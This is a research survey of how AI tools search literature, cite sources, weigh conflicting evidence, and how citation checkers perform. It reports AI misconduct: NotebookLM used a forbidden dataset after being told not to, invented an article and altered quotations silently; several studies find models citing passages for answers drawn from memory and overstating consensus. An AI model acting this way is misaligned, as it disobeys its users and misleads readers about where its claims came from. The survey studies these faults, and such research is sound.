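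Much of the shortfall came from restricted access. When the researchers logged in through a university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Before the login, Claude Code had found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society. The society's journals are free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code. Logging in gave the agents access to subscriptions and got them past such blocks, so the test cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

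The researchers excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because NotebookLM used the review's own public dataset after being told not to. NotebookLM also reported one article that does not exist.

### Exact quotations and wrong judgements

For the remaining tasks, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM received all 102 articles, so access no longer mattered. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article, recording the role the Spanish plume played in the article and a supporting quotation. A program checked the quotations, and the researchers compared the tools' classifications with those in the manual review.

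| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotations that were verbatim | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
| Substantial articles recognised | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 (79%) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 65 of 84 (77%) |

NotebookLM dropped or changed words in seven quotations without marking the change. Only 42 of its 94 verbatim quotations were on the page it cited.

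Recognising all 18 substantial articles is not impressive by itself, because a program that labelled every article substantial would do the same. That program's labels would be correct 18% of the time. Codex's "substantial" labels were correct 21% of the time, and Claude Code's 35%. Cohen's kappa was 0.09 for both Codex and NotebookLM, which is little better than chance, and 0.34 for Claude Code.

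A model can quote a source accurately and still misinterpret it. Codex's quotations were all exact, but it classified the articles no better than NotebookLM, which altered some of its quotations. An exact quotation proves that the article contains those words, but not that it discusses the subject in depth. Codex's database listed 84 articles as discussing the Spanish plume in depth, while the manual review found 18.

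The test counted every disagreement with the manual review as an error, but the review is one team's judgement, and some of the articles may be borderline. Borderline cases are still unlikely to explain most of Codex's 66 errors, particularly as Claude Code made about half as many with the same instructions.

The tools missed some articles and wrongly included others on a more specific question, whether an article describes a prefrontal trough (a zone of low pressure ahead of a cold front). The manual review lists seven such articles. Codex identified one of them and had no false positives, while NotebookLM identified six but wrongly included 33 others.

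### What two experts made of the syntheses

The same three tools then wrote a synthesis of the literature on ten themes. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms who had not worked on the original review, rated the results without knowing which tool had written which. They scored each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The average scores for accuracy and insight were:

| | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
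| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (Schultz) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy (Anderson-Frey) | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Insight (Schultz) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Insight (Anderson-Frey) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Both experts rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that both experts found little insight in the syntheses, but Schultz's insight score of 4.2 for Claude Code is hard to reconcile with that. The two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time. They also disagreed about which synthesis was best, so the ratings do not support a ranking of the tools. The prompt may have lowered the insight scores, because it contained many rules against unsupported statements and no request for interpretation.

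The tools overgeneralised about a whole body of research when describing where the literature agrees. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" and called the plume "the primary driver" of Europe's most severe summer storm hazards. Anderson-Frey challenged both phrases. The prompt had told the tools not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but Schultz noted that all three used unusually strong language on this theme.

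Other mistakes would have escaped anyone without training in meteorology. One synthesis described a warm conveyor belt, a current of warm air, as bringing cooler air. Another described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a citation to one of them would fully support the false description.

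Citing more articles did not solve the problem of judging their importance. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but also 61 of the passing mentions, for a total of 79. Codex cited only 27 articles and missed five of the substantial ones.

The tools did somewhat better when asked what research is still needed. Codex and Claude Code inferred gaps from what the articles lacked, and several of these gaps were close to the manual review's recommendations. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that the articles had already named. All three also went beyond the Spanish plume to broader subjects.

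Schultz also checked direct quotations in the syntheses. Codex used none, and all of Claude Code's that he checked were accurate. NotebookLM used two, and both were faulty. One had the wrong page number. The other was credited to a 2024 article by Fery and Faranda, but the sentence is not in the article and appears word for word in a referee's comment on their manuscript.

The prompt forbade web access and outside knowledge, so the sentence may have come from the model's training data, but the study does not establish this. A reader who searched for the sentence online could find it in a discussion of the right manuscript and wrongly conclude that the citation was sound.

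## Citations attached to answers that came from memory

Suppose a doctor gives a model a new guideline and asks for the recommended dose of a drug. The model answers 10 mg and cites the guideline, which does recommend 10 mg. The model may have read the dose there, or it may have learned the dose in training from an earlier edition and cited the guideline only because it was the document at hand. The doctor sees the same answer and citation either way.

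### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Its input contains one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising the city's nightlife. The model might produce the answer from memory and then look for a document containing the word "Berlin" to cite, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. A reader can see the mistake if the model cites the nightlife document. But if it cites the other one, the citation is correct, and nothing in the answer shows that the model produced it without using the document.

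Other researchers use "faithfulness" differently. What Goo and colleagues call citation faithfulness, for instance, is support.

Whether a document supports an answer depends only on the answer and the document as they are, but faithfulness also depends on what the model would have written if the document had been different. If the next edition of the guideline lowers the dose to 5 mg, a model that reads it will report 5 mg, while a model that relies on memory will keep recommending 10 mg and may still cite the guideline. Checking a hundred citations to the old edition would not have warned an overseer of this, because both models would have passed.

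A system that writes its answer first and searches for passages afterwards, as in one of the two set-ups that Gao and colleagues tested, cannot produce faithful citations, because the passages could not have influenced the answer. When the model has the passages in its input while it writes, it is harder to tell whether they influenced the answer.

### Planting words in a passage

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a few words that the answer had attributed to one passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The added words provide no evidence for the claim, so the researchers treated a new citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

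The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was random. It did so in 55% of cases when the answer had already cited the passage for something else, and in 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it. The paper's abstract says that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, but this is the highest of three results from a test designed to provoke the fault, so it does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Wallat and colleagues call the test preliminary.

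In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

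Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved 14.0% of citations on the question set that Wallat and colleagues used. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. The model, the choice of planted words and the counting rules all differed from the original test, so the gap between 14% and 57% has several possible causes.

Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with what the model did when they planted nothing. This comparison matters most for passages that the answer already cited for something else. Planting words in these passages did not raise their citation rate. If any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 100% without planting, because the researchers had picked those passages for being cited, and between 79% and 90% with the planted words.

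A more basic limitation is that the test changes the model's citation but not its answer. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him both times, so the result shows that a citation can follow matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the cartoon could even count as following the instructions, since the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and one of them now contained the matching words.

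They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one question set. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training. The rewards did not depend on the citations, so there was no particular reason for them to improve.

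### Changing a fact in the passage

To find out where the answer itself came from, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the facts in the passages:

1. Ask a question with retrieved passages in the input, and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace this number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
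3. Ask the question again. If the answer gives the false number, it came from the passages. If it gives the original number, it came from memory, because the passages no longer contain that number.
4. Check whether the sentence with the number has a citation.

In one case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. Qwen2.5-7B repeated this obvious error, writing that Apple had released the phone on 29 June 1967, and cited two passages. In another case, the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the same model gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages.

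Abbas and colleagues asked six open models 800 questions each. They left out cases where the question contained the number, and discarded most answers that gave both numbers or neither. Of the remaining 2,663 claims, 232 came from memory.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 12% |
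| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 (89%) | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 (94%) | 98% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters added citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages, so a citation from these models is almost no evidence that the answer came from a passage. The two smallest models often failed to cite anything.

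These percentages are based on few cases. A model that cited only 90% of its claims from memory would still cite 35 out of 35 about one time in 40. The data are enough to rule out that any of the four models usually omits the citation when it answers from memory, but not to rank them.

### What the substitution test leaves open

In this test, the citations on claims from memory are wrong as well as unfaithful. The edited passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* gave the year as 1952, which contradicted the answer. In ordinary use, they would have given 1977, and the same citation would have been correct but still unfaithful. Editing the passages makes such citations detectable, on the assumption that the model behaves the same way with unedited passages.

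That assumption is uncertain because a model may usually follow a passage and reject it only when the content seems absurd. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, the shares rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. They acknowledge that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, which is often a virtue. When memory and passage agree, both may contribute to the answer, and the test cannot measure how much each contributed.

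A model can follow its documents even when it can answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them, or 87%.

Small details of the procedure also matter. At first, the researchers edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

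Larger models may also detect the edits. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false number but flagged it as looking wrong, while the smaller models did this six times in total. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the share of Qwen2.5-14B's claims that came from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

They also tried to identify which claims came from memory using an entailment model, which did no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing passages that agree with their answers. This explanation does not fit the experiment, in which the cited passages contradicted the claims, though it would explain why a support check cannot find an unfaithful citation in ordinary use. A good entailment model should have detected the contradictions, so the result is at least partly due to a weak checker.

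### How one model decides to cite

None of these tests shows what happens inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) investigates this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. If this changes the output, the part of the model that produced the copied numbers influences the output.

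Van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model first received the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and then an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. The prompt told it to cite the document only if the document was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. After the answer, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. They scored each patch as follows:

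Score = (preference after the patch − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one set of activations from the first run into the second raises the preference to 1, the patch has restored 3 of the 6 points of difference, for a score of 0.5.

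Van Dort and Heuss found that the decision to cite depended on many parts of the model, mostly in the middle layers. They call these parts an "attributional ensemble". Disrupting a single attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another, could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite. But restoring any one head typically brought back only 10% to 30%, so the citation seems to require several conditions at once.

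One of these conditions appears to be that a name in the question matches one in the document. The first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later layers pass the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the activations at this second "Uganda" between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. Those activations evidently encode that the name also appears in the document.

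The activations at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive for the citation, although one would expect them to be especially important if the citation depended on the model having taken its answer from the document. When the researchers amplified the parts that promote citation by 20%, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a process that runs alongside answering and relies on shallow cues can determine whether the model cites.

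The evidence for matching names is good, but the evidence for two separate processes is weaker. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not tell how much the two processes overlap. When they applied the amplification to harder questions with several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, which suggests some overlap. The tests with irrelevant documents did not establish whether a matching name is enough to produce a citation. Testing that would require a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, such as "Uganda borders Kenya".

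### Evidence from commercial systems

The mechanistic evidence comes from small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internals to collect it. Leading commercial models may cite differently. Researchers could run the substitution test on those models, since it requires only control over the passages, but Abbas and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

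In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) used real-world changes instead of edited passages. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training and asked the models about them with web search turned on. In August 2026, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes and cited PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

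This looks like an answer from memory, but the cited article was also out of date, so the model may have taken the name from the search results. Walters and colleagues counted a citation as unfaithful only if the cited page contradicted the answer, which happened in 2.6% of Luna's answers. When they asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current ones. The outdated facts in those 27 cases must have come from somewhere other than the cited page, either memory or another search result. The method also misses every answer from memory that is still true.

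In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found that layout affects which source a model credits. They took pairs of web pages that support the same fact and made two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. With everything else in the search held constant, GPT-5.4 cited the structured version an average of 0.5 more times per answer than the prose version. The total number of citations did not rise. Selvam and Ghosh do not claim to know whether layout changed which page the model used or only which page it credited.

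### Whether a correct citation is enough

One could object that it doesn't matter to the reader where an answer came from. Scholars often know a fact before they look up a source for it, and their readers don't mind. If a model gives a dose of 10 mg and the guideline it cites recommends that dose, a doctor can check the guideline and rely on it, wherever the model got its answer. Faithfulness to the passages a model is given can even do harm, as when Qwen2.5-7B followed them and dated the iPhone to 1967.

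The objection is largely right for a single claim that the reader checks, but it is less convincing when the reader cannot judge the source. Wallat and colleagues point to legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and judging whether a passage supports the answer takes expertise. Such readers may take the citation as a sign that the model consulted the document, which is false when the citation is unfaithful.

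A model that looks for a passage to match its answer may overlook others that disagree. The cited passage is real evidence, but the reader does not learn that the evidence was mixed. A careful scholar who already knows a fact would notice a contradictory source while looking for a reference. Abbas and colleagues tested models with passages edited to give a different number from the models' original answer. The models usually followed the edited passages, but in 200 of the 232 cases where they kept their original answer, they still cited a passage.

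An overseer usually has to judge a system from a sample of its answers, and needs to predict whether it will follow a document that contains something new. Checking that the cited documents support the sampled answers cannot show this if the model could have answered from memory. An overseer who controls the documents can test it by changing a detail in a copy, such as the dose in a clinical guideline, preferably to another plausible value, and asking again to see whether the answer changes. This takes one more query per claim and no access to the model's internals, but it does not work for live web pages, which the overseer cannot edit.

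## Drawing a conclusion from conflicting or one-sided evidence

Sources disagree on many questions. Suppose the search in the earlier example, on green tea and blood pressure, had returned one small trial that found a benefit, four larger ones that found none, and three news stories about the small trial. A careful reader would notice the disagreement, give the larger trials more weight, and count the news stories and the small trial as one result. If good trials had conflicting results, or if none had measured blood pressure, the reader would not draw a conclusion. When a model declines to answer for such reasons, it is called abstaining.

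A model's search can skew the evidence before the model weighs it. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a comparison of three models, GPT-5.4 retrieved the highest share of highly credible web sources but drew on the least varied set.

### Judging the quality of sources

In early tests, models chose between sources mainly by relevance. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked five models questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. With each question, they gave the model two web paragraphs with opposite answers and recorded which answer it adopted. Models adopted a paragraph's answer much more often after the researchers added a line stating that the paragraph was about the question. Adding scientific references made little difference or made models less likely to adopt the answer. But the models had to answer yes or no. They were also given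 no web addresses or dates, so the test could not show whether they would favor a medical agency over a blog.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, did name the sources. They asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a particular news site gave a different figure, usually a false one, and asked again. Published reliability ratings were available for all 132 sites, so a sensible model would revise its answer more for a more reliable site.

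The models barely took a site's reliability into account. When two sites differed in reliability, the models revised their answers more for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, although both effects were tiny. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when given a false figure, more than any other model, but it was no better at taking the source into account.

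When asked to rate each site first, the models showed two weaknesses. Their ratings only partly matched the published ones (a correlation of 0.41), and the size of their revisions only partly matched their own ratings (a correlation of 0.46). The test may be a little harsh, because a news site's general reputation is weak evidence about, say, the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a more favourable result when sources contradicted each other. The 13 models it tested followed a consistent ranking of which kinds of source to believe, but repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could reverse their preference. The three news stories in the green tea example might therefore count for more than they should.

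Models also struggle to grade scientific evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 classified the quality of the evidence correctly for 38.8% of questions drawn from systematic reviews. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models biological hypotheses with experimental evidence of varying strength and relevance. The models could often tell which hypotheses were likelier, but the probabilities they stated did not match how often the hypotheses were true.

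### One false passage

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, would abstain when a passage gave a wrong answer. For 532 questions, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn named Anne Archer instead. The model received the altered passage along with four others that did not contain the answer. The table compares results for five set-ups, averaged over the models and two sets of questions.

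| Set-up | Answered with the false passage | Answered with good passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the passages lack enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about this first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the model's answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

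When none of the five passages contained an answer, models given the plain instruction to abstain answered at most 1% of the time. The false passage raised this to 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or fact and 3% were correct. Across all five set-ups, including the one without an instruction, the models gave 2,350 answers, of which 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 4.3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

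These models arguably followed their instructions. They were told to abstain when information was missing, and the false passage appeared to supply it. Nothing else in the input contradicted the passage, and the models could answer only 12% of the questions from memory. A person who had never heard of the song would have named Anne Archer too. The experiment shows that this instruction gives little protection against false information, but it does not test what a model does when its sources disagree. The two checks against memory prevented most of the false answers but also discarded many good ones. Setiawan did not test larger models.

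In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to write 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, spread over 77 websites, so that no model could answer from memory. Models could search and read without limit. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The true articles remained available, so models could still discover the error.

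With the false article, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5 and from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-5 barely searched more (6.6 tool calls per question, up from 6.5), and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. That comparison used a small sample, and the researchers had told participants that the websites were artificial, which may have made them more careful.

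Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely too heavily on the top result. But they tested the false article only in the top position, and they had written it for the specific topic of the question. Its close match to the question might have misled the models in any position, which would fit Wan and colleagues' finding about relevance. All six models came from OpenAI, and the newest was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

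### Choosing a side when the evidence is mixed

A model that searches badly may never find the evidence on one side of a claim. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) removed this possibility by giving models the evidence on both sides. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for which human annotators had gathered evidence from the web. The model read the claim and the evidence and returned one of four verdicts: "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting".

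Xu used 285 claims. Annotators had labelled the evidence as conflicting for 150 of them and insufficient for 35. The other 100 were clear-cut, with 50 supported and 50 refuted. Xu calls it a cherry-pick override when a model answers "supports" or "refutes" on a claim labelled conflicting.

One such claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models voted "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%. The panel's confidence averaged 90% when it wrongly chose a side on mixed evidence and 93% when it correctly judged a clear-cut claim, so accepting only confident verdicts would not have removed such errors without also rejecting many correct verdicts.

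Xu then tested four newer models one at a time. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 are commercial models from 2026, and the other two have publicly available weights. The main prompt strongly favoured the "conflicting" verdict. It listed four situations that call for this verdict, told the model not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting". A neutral version only named the four verdicts and briefly explained each.

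| Model | Chose a side on mixed evidence | Chose a side on insufficient evidence | Chose a side on mixed evidence, neutral prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

All four models chose a side on at least a fifth of the mixed claims, even with a prompt designed to prevent this. With the neutral prompt, which is probably closer to ordinary use, they did so on about three fifths. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate with the main prompt, but it also wrongly labelled 18% of the clear-cut claims as conflicting.

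The paper contradicts itself on whether the main prompt or the neutral one produced fewer of these false "conflicting" verdicts. The net change was at most 15 of the 100 clear-cut claims, so the main prompt did more good than harm either way.

On a second dataset, the four models chose a side on 24% to 38% of the mixed claims. GPT-OSS 120B, which had the highest rate on the first dataset, had the lowest on this one. The second dataset pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, so some of the apparent conflicts are updates, and a model that followed the newer sentence would be right.

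### Whether the models saw both sides

Xu used two methods to test whether the models had detected the conflicts. In the first, each model received the claim and evidence again in a new conversation, with no mention of verdicts. It was asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On clear-cut claims that they had judged correctly, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet 11.6%, so they were not answering yes to everything.

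Before running this check, Xu decided to count it only for models that recognised the conflict in at least 70% of the cases they had judged "conflicting". GPT-OSS 120B and Mistral Small 4 reached 56% and 54%, so their results are inconclusive.

In the second method, the model first listed the evidence for and against the claim. It then received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict under the main prompt. If it still chose a side on a mixed claim, Xu checked whether its list contained evidence for the other side.

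| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral Small 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose a side, one stage | 29.3% | 30.2% | 48.3% | 21.6% |
| Chose a side, two stages | 18.0% | 22.1% | 38.9% | 25.0% |
| Had listed opposing evidence | 18 of 27 | 23 of 33 | 27 of 58 | 13 of 37 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side, they had written down opposing evidence in about two thirds of cases, typically two items. This result agrees well with the first check, although the two checks used different questions.

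Making the list led three of the four models to choose a side on fewer mixed claims, but part of the gain came from using the "conflicting" verdict more freely. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 17 fewer mixed claims but wrongly labelled 11 more clear-cut claims as conflicting. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 12 fewer mixed claims and mislabelled three more clear-cut ones. Only GPT-OSS 120B improved, by 14 claims, without a measurable increase in mislabelled clear-cut claims.

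The totals also hide changes in both directions. The list corrected 14 of Mistral Small 4's 32 one-sided verdicts, but the total rose to 37, so the model must have newly chosen a side on 19 other claims. Some of this is probably random variation. When Xu ran GPT-OSS 120B through two hosting services with the same prompt, the verdicts matched on only 78% of the claims.

### Why models choose a side

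A model might choose a side because it failed to detect the conflict, because it detected the conflict but gave it little weight, or because the task format encouraged a verdict.

The format has the largest measured effect. The panel of older models chose a side on 89% of the mixed claims when it had no "conflicting" option, and on 19% when it had one. For the newer models, switching from the neutral prompt to the main one removed between a quarter and two thirds of the one-sided verdicts. But the format cannot fully explain the remaining errors, because the models had a suitable verdict available and clear instructions to use it.

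GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 probably detected most of the remaining conflicts and discounted them. The first check alone would be weaker evidence for this, because asking a model directly about both sides may lead it to notice something it missed when choosing its verdict. In the two-stage version, the model already had its own list of opposing evidence when it chose. These two models may still have missed the conflict in about a third of their errors, and it is unclear whether the other two models mostly missed conflicts or discounted them.

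The models also chose a side when the evidence was insufficient, although in the first check they rarely described such evidence as two-sided. This suggests a general tendency to give a verdict rather than a specific difficulty with conflicting evidence. Xu suggests, but did not test, that the tendency may arise because training and evaluation often reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. It might also contribute to the false claims of consensus in literature syntheses, and it would matter for a model that judges debates.

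The study by Ashkinaze and colleagues also found a gap between what models can recognise and what they do. The models rated news sites but then only partly used the ratings. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports a related gap. Models' internal activations carry information about the strength of clinical evidence that their stated grades do not reflect.

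Discounting the opposing evidence is sometimes justified. Someone could read the evidence on face masks, note the exception for lung patients, and still reasonably conclude that this evidence refutes the general claim. Xu asked two people to label 20 claims using written rules. One judged three claims to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, but they did not pick any of the same claims. Xu therefore reports no human-confirmed error rate, and some of the verdicts counted as overrides may be defensible.

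## Detecting and correcting bad citations

Some of the faults in the previous sections are much easier to find than others. A program can check whether a reference exists and whether a quotation matches its source word for word. Judging whether a passage supports a claim takes a person or a capable model, and judging whether the claim fits the document as a whole also requires reading all of it.

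A checker's catch rate is the share of bad citations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good citations it flags by mistake. Papers usually call the catch rate "recall", but it differs from citation recall, which describes how well an answer cites its claims.

### Looking up references

A lookup tool extracts each entry from a reference list and searches for it in bibliographic databases. It can catch invented works and wrong details, such as a false DOI, but it does not check whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for.

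In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from mismatched authors to works they could not verify.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
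| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. Some false alarms came from errors in reading the PDF and others from gaps in the databases. Three documents are too few to rank the five tools, but every tool raised many false alarms.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which had false details or matched no work. Their checker, which searches the web and then scholarly databases, caught 95% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. GPT-5.2 caught 78% and wrongly flagged 48%, and the commercial checker GPTZero caught 72% and wrongly flagged 47%. The same team built the checker and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

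They also built an artificial test set by altering clean database entries. They argue that it resembles real data because GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both sets. However, GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the good references in the artificial set and 47% of those in the real one. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the good references in the artificial set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of them and 26% of those in the real set. A checker's false-alarm rate on clean entries is therefore a poor guide to its performance on real reference lists.

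The manuscript checker in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) caught 67 of 68 planted errors with no false alarms. But these errors were citations with no entry in the bibliography and broken cross-references, which a program can find without a database. A model graded 379 of the checker's findings on real papers and judged 14% correct, 60% wrong, and the rest uncertain. The developers have since added a new matching engine, so the current version may do better.

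False alarms can harm authors when conferences act on them. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) takes some of its test cases from 647 papers that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, rejected without review for fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr advise checking every flagged reference by hand.

### From invented cases to misstated ones

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI checkers on five kinds of error in American legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by older language models about what a case had decided, only 42 of which were correct. The checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows the catch rates of two checkers on the 390 test items.

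| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| One or two quoted words are wrong | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors overall and Claude Code caught 63%, but only 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct, compared with 76% of Claude Code's. The two ran on different agent software, so the models alone may not explain the differences. For both, a smaller share of flags would be correct on ordinary filings, where errors are rarer.

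Some false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database, where lookups failed for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 elsewhere, for example in a later court document that cited the same case. Page numbers were also hard to check, because a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

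Other alarms were correct. The checkers found more than ten citation errors in the original briefs, such as "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460", and the researchers corrected the labels. Tests that treat every unaltered citation as correct will therefore slightly overstate the false-alarm rate.

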